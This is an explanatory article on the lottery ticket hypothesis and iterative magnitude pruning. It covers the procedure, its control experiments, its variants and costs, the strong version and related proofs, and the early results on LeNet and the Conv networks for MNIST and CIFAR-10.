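# Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis: which sparse subnetworks train to full accuracy, and how well the results replicate

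## Pruning, sparse networks and the claim of the hypothesis

The lottery ticket hypothesis is the conjecture that a large neural network, before any training, contains a much smaller network that could train alone to the same accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, using evidence from iterative magnitude pruning. This procedure trains a network, deletes the weights smallest in magnitude, returns the remaining weights to their starting values and repeats. In the lottery analogy, a few groups of connections in a large network happen to draw random starting values from which training goes well.

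### Networks, training and the usual test cases

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so the same weights apply at every position. A network with all its connections is called dense. Removing many of them, which is equivalent to fixing their weights at zero, makes it sparse.

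Training starts with random initialisation, which sets each weight to a random value, usually drawn from a bell curve whose width depends on the size of the layer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes the weights step by step. Each step takes a small random batch of labelled examples, calculates the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move, and a learning rate schedule sets how that rate changes over the run. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained one standard network for 63,000 steps, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at steps 32,000 and 48,000. These settings matter because some lottery ticket results hold at one learning rate and fail at another. Test accuracy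 is the share of correct answers on examples that played no part in training. Researchers often hold back a separate set of examples, the validation set, to judge when to stop training.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. It is easy: even simple networks get about 98% right.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.
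- ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes and is much the hardest of the three.

The same networks also recur. LeNet here means LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network for MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and 266,000 weights. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights. ResNets have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. ResNet-50, the usual choice for ImageNet, has about 25 million weights. ResNet-20, for CIFAR-10, has only 274,000, hardly more than LeNet and about a fiftieth of VGG-16, so it has far fewer weights to spare than VGG-16 on the same task. (Frankle and Carbin's "Resnet-18" is really ResNet-20, as Frankle and colleagues later pointed out; ResNet-18 is a separate network.) Transformers, the basis of modern language models, use attention, which calculates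 how strongly each item in a sequence should draw on each of the others.

### Pruning before 2018

Pruning means deleting weights from a network, traditionally after training. The practice dates from the 1980s, and early methods such as Optimal Brain Damage used second derivatives of the loss to estimate which weights could be deleted. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used a cruder criterion, the size of the weight. They trained a network, deleted every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and then trained the remaining connections further, starting from their trained values. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with its error unchanged at 42.8%, and the ImageNet version of VGG-16 went from 138 million to 10.3 million, also with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining,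 AlexNet could lose only about half its connections before accuracy fell, compared with almost nine in ten with retraining and several rounds of pruning.

These savings applied only to using the finished network. The original AlexNet took 75 hours to train, and pruning it took another 173 hours of retraining. If a tenth of the weights is enough after training, why not train a network of that size from the start?

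The common view was that training a pruned network from scratch did not work. Han and colleagues advised against giving the surviving connections new random values, arguing that features in a trained network adapt to one another and that gradient descent fails to find a good solution again once some layers are reinitialized. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) measured the difference in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*. They used structured pruning, which removes whole filters, while Han's group had used unstructured pruning, which removes single weights. A pruned ResNet-56 had 6.94% error on CIFAR-10 after retraining from its trained weights and 8.69% after training from scratch. They suggested that networks of small capacity may be hard to train. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) reports a similar comparison for its pruned ResNet-56, with 6.88% error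 after retraining and 7.66% from scratch.

This was modest evidence for a general belief, since the gap was under 0.4 percentage points in the other two networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, VGG-16 and ResNet-110. Later in 2018, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* reported the reverse for structured pruning on ImageNet, where pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 almost always did better when trained from scratch than after fine-tuning (further training from the inherited weights). But *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found fine-tuning generally ahead in its own comparison, and well ahead on ImageNet.

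### The hypothesis, exactly

Earlier researchers had started the surviving connections from their trained values or from new random ones. Frankle and Carbin instead reset each surviving connection to the random value it had before training. They hypothesized that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, when trained on its own from those same starting values, can reach the full network's test accuracy in no more steps than the full network needs.

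Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, and let θ₀ be its random starting weights. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. The subnetwork starts with weights m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, if a network with four weights starts at (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1), the subnetwork starts at (0.3, 0, 0, 0.5). The mask stays fixed, so the weights it sets to zero remain zero throughout training.

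Now train the dense network from θ₀. It reaches its lowest validation loss at some step j, with test accuracy a. Train f(x; m ⊙ θ) from m ⊙ θ₀ on the same data, and it reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, at least one mask m exists for which

- a′ ≥ a (comparable accuracy),
- j′ ≤ j (no more training steps),
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ| (far fewer weights), where ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask and |θ| counts all the weights.

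Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork, f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), a winning ticket. Those they found in small image networks kept at most 10–20% of the weights.

The hypothesis claims that a mask exists but doesn't say how to find it. Frankle and Carbin found their masks by training the dense network first, so their method doesn't avoid the training that a ticket might have saved. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) call attempts to skip that step "broadly unsuccessful". In *No Free Prune*, they offer a theoretical explanation, arguing that a good mask must carry a lot of information about the training data and that pruning before training cannot supply enough of it. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a search may fail even when a winning ticket exists. Finally, it sets no numerical threshold for ≪, which leaves open how small a subnetwork must be before its success is interesting.

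Later experiments on larger networks reset the weights to their values from an early step of training rather than to their initial values θ₀, so they test a weaker claim.

### The conjecture about SGD

Frankle and Carbin also proposed an "untested conjecture" that SGD in effect picks out a subnetwork with good starting values and trains it. Under this conjecture, a dense network trains successfully because it contains such a subnetwork, a winning ticket. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so each added connection doubles the number of subnetworks that might have good starting values.

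Popular accounts often conflate this conjecture with the hypothesis, but neither implies the other. The hypothesis is about what a subnetwork can do when it trains alone, while the conjecture is about what happens inside the dense network when all the weights are training. A subnetwork might train well in isolation even if the dense network reached its solution in a way that relied on the other 90% of the weights. Training tickets on their own, however often it succeeds, therefore cannot settle whether the conjecture is true, and Frankle and Carbin said explicitly that they had not shown it empirically.

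### The strong version

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without any training of its weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) supported it with experiments in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They gave every weight a score, kept the top-scoring 30% of weights in each layer, and used SGD to adjust the scores without changing the weights. In a Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights that reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, reaches the same accuracy, while a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The subnetwork's result also needed an initialisation in which all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude and only their signs are random. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 68%.

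Proofs followed quickly. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed that for any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and polynomially wider contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose outputs match the target's to any chosen precision. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor, which it showed is close to the minimum for networks of constant depth. Matching a single weight to within ε with one random number takes about 1/ε draws. But n draws have 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own sum, so if sums are allowed, a number of draws proportional to log(1/ε) is enough. For a precision of one in a thousand, that means ten draws instead of a thousand, up to a constant factor. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*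 (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to attention and to Transformers without normalisation layers (which rescale the signals between layers). In experiments, *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) got 80% on CIFAR-10 from an image Transformer with half its weights deleted and none trained, against 87% for the trained network.

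These theorems start from a target network and build a bigger random one around it. They leave open whether a network of the size people actually train contains a small subnetwork that trains well from its own starting weights. They therefore don't prove the original hypothesis, although *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts them as proofs. They also don't make the subnetwork easy to find, since Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general. Practical searches use labelled data and gradient descent, so they still involve training, but of the mask rather than the weights.

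### Two controls, and two kinds of sparsity

A network pruned to a fifth of its weights and reset to their initial values in θ₀ might train to full accuracy for several reasons. The mask may have selected the right connections, or the surviving weights may have had lucky starting values. It may also be that any fifth of the weights is enough for the task, in which case the experiment doesn't show that this subnetwork is special.

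Two controls separate these possibilities. Random pruning tests the choice of connections by keeping the same number of weights but selecting them at random. Random reinitialisation tests the starting values by keeping the mask but drawing new starting weights θ₀′ from the same distribution, so the network trains from m ⊙ θ₀′. Frankle and colleagues ran both on LeNet with 3.5% of its weights left. The full network reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST and the winning ticket 98.2%. Accuracy fell to 97.5% with new starting weights and to 96.7% with randomly chosen connections, so both the mask and the starting values affected accuracy in this small network.

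Comparison with random pruning can't isolate the effect of choosing particular weights, because a mask chosen by weight size usually also thins some layers more than others. A finer control shuffles the mask within each layer, which keeps the number of weights in each layer but randomises which ones remain. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) applied this control to SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, three methods that choose a mask before training. All three had generally beaten random pruning, which suggested that they located useful connections. After shuffling, their accuracy stayed the same or rose, so they had found a good proportion of weights to keep in each layer but not which individual weights to keep. The papers that introduced GraSP and SynFlow had included neither shuffling nor reinitialisation.

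The comparison with random pruning also helps define "far fewer weights". A subnetwork is matching if, trained alone, it reaches the accuracy of the full network, though in practice Frankle and colleagues allow a shortfall of up to 0.2 percentage points. A sparsity, the fraction of weights deleted, is trivial if randomly pruned networks also match. In their experiments, sparsities were trivial for ResNet-20 until a fifth of its weights were deleted, and for VGG-16 until 83.2% were. Training to full accuracy with three quarters of the weights deleted would therefore be evidence for winning tickets in ResNet-20 but not in VGG-16.

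This boundary can vary between experiments on the same architecture, however. In the paper on pruning at initialisation, Frankle and colleagues put the limit for random pruning of VGG-16 at 20% of weights deleted, whereas the figure above implies 83%. The 83% figure includes subnetworks that start from any of several early training steps and allows small drops in accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference. A claim to have found a winning ticket therefore needs a random baseline run with the same code and training settings.

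## The pruning procedure, step by step

Frankle and colleagues generalised the version of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) that Frankle and Carbin had used. In the general form, the surviving weights return to their values at a chosen training step k, where k = 0 is the original initialisation. The user also chooses the final training step T, the number of rounds N and the fraction p of surviving weights to delete in each round.

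1. Draw random starting weights W₀.
2. Set every entry of the mask m to 1.
3. Train the full network from W₀ to step k and save the result, W_k.
4. Carry out steps 5 and 6 N times.
5. Train the network from m ⊙ W_k to step T, and call the trained weights W_T.
6. Rank the surviving weights by their absolute values in W_T, and set the mask entries of the smallest fraction p to 0.
7. Return W_k and m.

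The trained weights W_T serve only to rank the surviving weights in step 6. The next round resets the remaining weights to their values in W_k and trains them with a new random order of examples. Deleted weights stay deleted. Because the last round ends with a deletion, testing whether the final subnetwork is matching requires one more training run, from m ⊙ W_k. If k = 0, step 3 does nothing and a matching subnetwork is a winning ticket. Larger networks usually need a small positive k, because their early training is too sensitive to SGD noise.

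### An example with eight weights

The example below prunes a network with eight weights and k = 0, deleting half of the surviving weights in each of two rounds. The values are invented.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ | w₇ | w₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| After first training | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
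| Mask after round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart from | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After second training | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask after round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-shot mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first training run, the four largest weights in magnitude are w₁, w₄, w₂ and w₆. The procedure keeps these, resets them to their initial values and trains them again without the other four. This time w₂ grows to 1.0 in magnitude while w₄ ends at 0.5, and the second round keeps w₁ and w₂. The resulting subnetwork starts from their initial values, 0.4 and −0.3.

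One-shot pruning deletes six weights at once, using the first ranking, and keeps w₁ and w₄. Both masks have a density of 25%, but they share only one weight because iterative pruning ranks the remaining weights again after deleting some. Neither method restores deleted weights, so w₈ stays deleted even if it would have been useful in the smaller network.

### Rounds and densities

If each round prunes a fraction p of the remaining weights, a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ is left after n rounds. The usual choice of p is 20%, which leaves 51% of the weights after 3 rounds, 21% after 7, 11% after 10 and 3.5% after 15. This is why papers often report densities such as 16.8% (8 rounds) and 8.6% (11 rounds). Each round removes fewer weights than the one before, from 20% of the original weights in the first round to 2.7% in the tenth.

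To reach a target density d in exactly n rounds, set (1 − p)ⁿ = d and solve for p, which gives

p = 1 − d^(1/n).

Reaching a density of 10% requires deleting 90% of the weights in one round, 37% of the remaining weights in each of five rounds, or 21% in each of ten. Frankle and Carbin write the per-round rate as p^(1/n)%, where p is the total percentage to delete, but this formula doesn't give the correct rate. For p = 90 and n = 10, it gives 1.6% per round, which would leave 85% of the weights after ten rounds.

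An alternative is to delete the same number of weights in each step. To reach 10% density in ten steps, each step must remove 9% of the original weights. That is 9% of the remaining weights in the first step but 47% in the last, which starts with only 19% of the network left. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared the two schedules in *One Shot vs. Iterative* and found that deleting a fixed percentage of the remaining weights did better in most cases.

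On LeNet, Frankle and Carbin found that deleting 10% or 20% per round preserved accuracy down to smaller sizes than deleting 40% or more. They chose 20% as a compromise because it kept much of the benefit of 10% and needed far fewer runs. Reaching a density of 3.5% takes 15 rounds at 20% but 32 at 10%.

### Ranking within layers or across the network

Step 6 can be done layerwise or globally. Layerwise pruning ranks the weights in each layer separately and deletes the same percentage from each. Global pruning ranks the weights of all layers together and deletes the smallest, so some layers lose a larger percentage than others.

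The choice matters most when layers differ greatly in size. The CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19 has 20 million weights, with 1,728 in its first convolutional layer and 2.35 million in its last. After 19 rounds of layerwise pruning at 20%, the last layer would still have about 34,000 weights, but the first would have 25. Since the first layer has 64 filters, at least 39 of them would have no weights left.

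Frankle and Carbin conjectured that small layers become bottlenecks in this way, and their results are consistent with this. Using learning rate warmup, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 down to 6.9% density with layerwise pruning and down to 1.5% with global pruning. Global pruning also did better on ResNet-20, but by a smaller margin, and its layers are more similar in size. Initialisation probably contributes too, because standard schemes give wide layers smaller starting weights, so a shared threshold tends to remove more from those layers.

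Global pruning can cause layer collapse, in which nearly all of a layer's weights lie below the shared threshold and the layer is removed, so no signal passes through it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) identifies layer collapse as a frequent cause of the sharp accuracy losses of one-shot pruning at high sparsity.

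A third option is to prune different types of layer at different rates. Frankle and Carbin did this for Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, cut-down VGG networks with two, four and six convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. In each round, they deleted 20% of the remaining fully connected weights, but only 10% of the remaining convolutional weights in Conv-2 and Conv-4 and 15% in Conv-6. The convolutional layers in Conv-2 hold only 38,000 of its 4.3 million weights. After ten rounds, Conv-2 keeps 35% of its convolutional weights and 11% of its fully connected ones. Any rate from 10% to 20% seemed reasonable for the convolutional layers.

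They also pruned each type of layer alone. Pruning only convolutional weights gave higher test accuracy and faster learning, while pruning only fully connected weights generally made both worse. But fully connected layers contain 99% of the weights in Conv-2 and 89% in Conv-4, so pruning the convolutions alone can't make these networks much smaller.

### Exempt layers and other details

The output layer is usually pruned differently from the other layers. In LeNet it has only 1,000 of the 266,000 weights, and Frankle and Carbin found that pruning it stopped being useful much earlier than pruning the other layers, so they deleted 10% of it per round instead of 20%. Their LeNet densities are therefore 21.1% and 3.6%, slightly above the 21.0% and 3.5% that 0.8ⁿ gives.

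In the larger networks, Frankle and Carbin did not prune the 5,120 output weights of VGG-19, or the 640 output weights of ResNet-20 and the 2,560 weights in its shortcuts that change the size of the signal. They considered these too small a share of the network to matter. The exempt weights are about 1% of ResNet-20 at the start, but after 15 rounds only about 9,400 of the prunable weights remain, and the 3,200 exempt ones make up a quarter of the network. Its density is then 4.7% if the count includes them and 3.5% if it doesn't. Papers that compare subnetworks at extreme sparsities need to count exempt weights in the same way.

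Networks also contain parameters that are not connections. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum. Batch normalisation standardises the signals in each channel over a batch of examples, then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another. These parameters are few, and setting a channel's multiplier to zero would block the channel's whole signal, so implementers commonly exempt them from pruning. The figure of 266,000 for LeNet counts only connections. Exempt parameters still return to their step-k values in each round, because W_k is the state of the whole network.

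Each round must rank only the surviving weights. If the ranking includes the zeros from earlier rounds, they fill the bottom 20% in the second round and no further weights are removed. Deleted weights must also stay at zero during training. Many optimisers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, which can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) keep deleted weights at zero by applying the mask three times in every training step: to the weights before the network computes its output, to the gradients, and to the weights again after the update.

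### One-shot or iterative

One-shot pruning needs only one training run to produce a mask. Frankle and Carbin showed that it finds winning tickets in LeNet, with test accuracy above the full network's down to a density of 5.2%. Iterative pruning preserved full accuracy down to 3.6%, and its tickets learned faster at small sizes. Frankle and Carbin wanted the smallest possible tickets, so they used iterative pruning in the rest of their paper. Frankle and colleagues also used iterative pruning for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but switched to one-shot pruning for ImageNet to save computation, so their ImageNet results don't show how small a ticket iterative pruning could have found.

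Whether iterative pruning beats one-shot pruning depends on the network and the sparsity. Ma, Yuan and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* that one-shot pruning could do equally well in networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that define ResNets. Janusz and colleagues found one-shot pruning better at lower sparsities and iterative pruning better at higher ones. Their results are only indirect evidence about lottery tickets, because after each deletion they kept the trained weights and trained further at a tenth of the original learning rate, instead of resetting the weights to earlier values.

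### Resetting between rounds

Another variant resets the surviving weights to their starting values only once, after the final round of pruning. Between rounds, training continues from the weights' current values. This adds a single reset to the older train-prune-retrain method of Han and colleagues.

Frankle and Carbin compared the two versions on LeNet and on Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6. Resetting in every round maintained higher validation accuracy, and faster learning, down to smaller network sizes in all four. Both versions finish with survivors at the same original values, so only the masks can account for the difference. A likely reason is that with a reset in every round, the ranking comes from a run that began where the final subnetwork will begin. With continued training, the later rankings come from weights that have already been through several full runs. (Learning rate rewinding,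 a later method, also keeps the trained values between rounds, but it never resets them.)

### What the procedure costs

Pruning for N rounds takes N + 1 training runs, N to produce the masks and one to train the final subnetwork. If k is above zero, the first k steps run only once, so the total is k + (N + 1)(T − k) steps.

Training length is often given in epochs, or single passes through the training examples, and 160 epochs is common for CIFAR-10. Ten rounds leave 11% of the weights, so reaching about 90% sparsity and training the result takes 11 runs, or 1,760 epochs. Ma and colleagues give the same total for 11 iterations. Arora and Teuscher report 3,058 epochs for a ResNet-20 with 1.44% of its weights remaining. That density equals 0.8¹⁹, which implies 19 rounds. The formula then gives 20 runs from epoch 7.5 to epoch 160, plus the first 7.5 epochs, for a total of 3,057.5, which rounds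 to the reported figure.

Each round's training run also tests the mask from the round before, so one pass through the loop measures accuracy at every density it reaches. But the runs have to happen in sequence, and a reliable result requires repeating the whole sequence from several initialisations. Frankle and Carbin trained variants of LeNet more than 3,000 times just to explore settings. Because a ResNet-20 experiment took 15 to 30 consecutive runs, they cut each run from the original recipe's 64,000 steps to 30,000, which affected how well the networks in these first experiments were trained.

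Later runs should in principle need less computation because the network is smaller. If computation fell in proportion to density, 11 runs with 20% of the remaining weights pruned between runs would take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰, or about 4.6, times the computation of one dense run. In practice, each run takes about as long as the first because ordinary graphics processors gain little speed from zeros scattered irregularly through a layer.

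### Attempts to shorten the loop

Arora and Teuscher replace the rounds of pruning with a direct search for the mask. They train ResNet-20 for 7.5 epochs, freeze its weights and assign each weight a probability of survival. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the dense network's. Finally, they keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train that subnetwork in the usual way. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results at 1.44% density with those of SNIP and SynFlow, which prune before any training.

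| Method | Epochs in total | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMP with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Mask search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Mask search, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |

The search comes within a percentage point of IMP with about a tenth of the training. At 0.7% density it overtakes IMP, reaching 74.0% accuracy after 7.9 minutes, against 68.3% after 95.2 minutes. None of these subnetworks matches the accuracy of the full ResNet-20, which Frankle and colleagues measured at 91.7%. The comparison shows which method loses less accuracy when the network is far too sparse to reach full accuracy.

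Qureshi and colleagues instead prune during a single training run, an approach Zhu and Gupta introduced in 2018 as automated gradual pruning. The target sparsity rises linearly from zero to its final value. At the start of each epoch, the method ranks the surviving weights across the whole network by magnitude and permanently deletes the smallest. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the dense network reached 95.27% accuracy, and the pruned networks averaged 95.24% at 80% sparsity, 95.06% at 90% and 93.86% at 95% over five random seeds. Ranking by magnitude matters here, since at 72.9% sparsity it gave 95.08%, while deleting random weights on the same schedule gave 92.35%.

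Their headline comparison with the lottery ticket procedure is misleading. They compared their 95.12% accuracy at 72.9% sparsity with the 90.5% that Frankle and Carbin reported for "Resnet-18" at the same sparsity. But Frankle and Carbin's network was the mislabelled ResNet-20, which has 271,000 weights, while theirs has 11.2 million. Even after pruning, their network keeps about 3 million weights, eleven times as many as the ResNet-20 had before pruning. They also took the baseline from the published paper without rerunning it. The experiment shows that one run can yield an accurate sparse network, which is enough for someone who only wants to compress a model. It doesn't test the lottery ticket hypothesis, because they never returned the weights to an earlier state or trained the final sparse network alone from the start.

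Another way to save computation is to prune during a process that already requires repeated training, such as active learning. In each round of active learning, a model selects the unlabelled examples that seem most informative, people label them, and the model trains again from its starting point on the enlarged set. *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026) adds one pruning step to each round. The round begins by reactivating some deleted weights at random, because a weight that was useless earlier may become useful as the data change. The method then trains the network, deletes the smallest weights, briefly trains the rest from their current values, and uses this sparse model to choose the next examples.

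They tested six rules for choosing examples. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, one common rule gave a final accuracy of 52.29% with 95% of the prunable weights deleted, against 52.48% for the dense model. Random deletion in the same loop gave 17.46%. The pruned models passed a statistical test in 20 of 24 cases across two datasets and two labelling budgets. The test checked whether accuracy, averaged over the labelling rounds, was less than half a percentage point below the dense model's. All four failures were on CIFAR-100 with the larger budget.

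On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the pruned models matched the accuracy of the dense ones with roughly half the arithmetic operations. This is a theoretical count, not a measured saving in time. The extra training after each deletion averaged 3.8 epochs, compared with about 57 for the main run.

Tscheschner and colleagues call the resulting networks winning tickets, but the term fits poorly. Their CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet models start each round from a checkpoint already trained on the unlabelled images, not from random weights. The reported accuracy also comes from a network that trained with extra connections before they were pruned, not with the final mask alone from the start. Iteration was not essential for accuracy at this sparsity, since one-shot pruning after a dense run in each round reached 52.18%. Iteration does let every run after the first use a sparse network,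 but this saves computation only on hardware that can exploit the zeros.

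## What the first experiments found in small networks

The earliest lottery ticket experiment used XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden neurons can represent XOR. But when Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 such networks from random starting values, only 49.1% learned to separate the two classes. With ten hidden neurons, 98.5% did. They then trained ten-neuron networks, deleted two neurons per round until two remained, and returned those two to their starting values. Both the original network and the pruned one succeeded in 91.5% of the trials.

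All two-neuron networks of this type have the same connections, so the rise from 49.1% to 91.5% came from the starting values of the two surviving neurons. The cause of an improvement is harder to identify in larger networks, because deleting individual weights also changes which neurons are connected.

### Networks, settings and the measure of speed

The published paper covers six image networks. Four of them were trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

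| Network | Data | Weights | Optimiser and learning rate | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | Adam, 0.0012 | 50,000 | 60 |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | Adam, 0.0002 | 20,000 | 60 |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | Adam, 0.0003 | 25,000 | 60 |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | Adam, 0.0003 | 30,000 | 60 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | SGD with momentum, from 0.1 | 30,000 | 128 |
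| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | SGD with momentum, from 0.1 | 112,000 | 64 |

Conv-2 has the fewest layers of the three Conv networks but the most weights. Each pair of convolutional layers ends by shrinking the image, so the first fully connected layer in the deeper networks receives fewer values and needs fewer weights.

For LeNet and the Conv networks, Frankle and Carbin averaged five trials, each from a different random initialisation. They also trained every ticket from three new sets of starting weights, for a total of fifteen reinitialised runs at each density. They measured learning speed by the early-stopping step, where validation loss is lowest, which they identified after training each network for its full number of steps. An early minimum can mean that a network learned quickly or that it began to overfit early, so the step is informative only alongside the accuracy at that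 step.

In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle (2019) recalls that he was new to machine learning and had made up several of the networks he tested because he didn't know the standard ones. The NeurIPS conference rejected the lottery ticket paper in 2018, and its reviewers worried that he had hand-picked the settings. The version that won a best paper award at the ICLR conference in 2019 had about thirty more pages of experiments with other settings.

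### LeNet on MNIST

LeNet learned faster the more it was pruned, until 21.1% of its weights, or about 56,000, remained. At that point it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, or about 30 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. With 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 weights, speed and accuracy had both fallen back to the full network's level.

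Networks with the same masks but new random starting weights learned more slowly with each round of pruning. Their accuracy fell below the full network's at 21.1% density, after seven rounds, whereas the tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9%, after sixteen. At 21% density, a ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as its reinitialised copies and was half a percentage point more accurate.

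All these networks classified the training images perfectly by the end of training as long as at least 5% of the weights remained, but the reinitialised ones were less accurate on new images. Earlier pruning work had suggested a different problem, that gradient descent cannot find a good solution in a small network. The tickets kept their advantage after the early-stopping point. At step 50,000 they were still up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on new images than the full network, although both had perfect training accuracy.

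One-shot pruning showed the same pattern over a narrower range. Its tickets learned faster than the full network at densities from 67.5% down to 17.6%.

The extra experiments for ICLR mostly support the LeNet result. With Adam, Frankle and Carbin found that pruning sped up learning and raised accuracy at every learning rate they tried. With plain SGD at rates of 0.4 and 0.8, the tickets kept their performance with less than 1% of the weights left. With SGD and momentum, however, the full network was most accurate at a rate of 0.025, and pruning at that rate only lowered accuracy. Some of the improvement over the full network at other settings may therefore be due to the full network performing below its best.

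Frankle and Carbin also varied LeNet's size. Whatever the size of the original network, its tickets fell back to the original accuracy when about 9,000 to 15,000 weights remained. At any given number of remaining weights, tickets from bigger networks were more accurate. This could be because bigger networks hold more lottery tickets, but Frankle and Carbin pointed out another explanation. A bigger network pruned to 10,000 weights still has more neurons than a smaller one pruned to 10,000, so it can form sparse arrangements that the smaller one can't.

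### Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 on CIFAR-10

The gains were larger on CIFAR-10. The table gives each network's best result relative to its unpruned version and the density at which it occurred.

| Network | Greatest gain in speed | Greatest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times, at 8.8% | 3.4 points, at 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times, at 9.2% | 3.5 points, at 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times, at 15.1% | 3.3 points, at 26.4% |

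All three networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

Reinitialisation slowed learning here too, and accuracy fell sooner than in the tickets. But at moderate densities, the reinitialised versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept their accuracy and even improved on the full network. Frankle and Carbin suggested that the ticket's structure may be enough to raise accuracy when pruning is moderate. So in these two networks, a pruned network beating the full one doesn't prove that its starting values helped. The evidence for the starting values is the gap between the ticket and its reinitialised copies, which appears only as the network gets sparser.

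These networks also had a lot of room for improvement. In Frankle and Carbin's runs for choosing learning rates, the full Conv-4 got 74.9% on the validation set, while standard networks such as VGG-16 get above 93% on CIFAR-10 test images. Conv-4 classified its training images perfectly, so it was overfitting badly, and almost any form of regularization might have helped. Dropout, a common form that switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step, raised the full Conv-4 to 77.6% on its own, and pruning alone raised it to 78.6%.

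Pruning and dropout together reached 82.6% accuracy at 7.6% density, which suggests that pruning does more than reproduce dropout's effect. Conv-6 went from 79.1% to 81.3% with dropout, 81.5% with pruning and 84.8% with both. However, pruning sped up learning less when the networks used dropout. The pruned Conv-4 learned at most 1.58 times as fast as the full network with dropout, compared with 4.27 times without dropout, and Conv-2 showed no clear gain in speed at any learning rate. The dropout runs were also three times as long.

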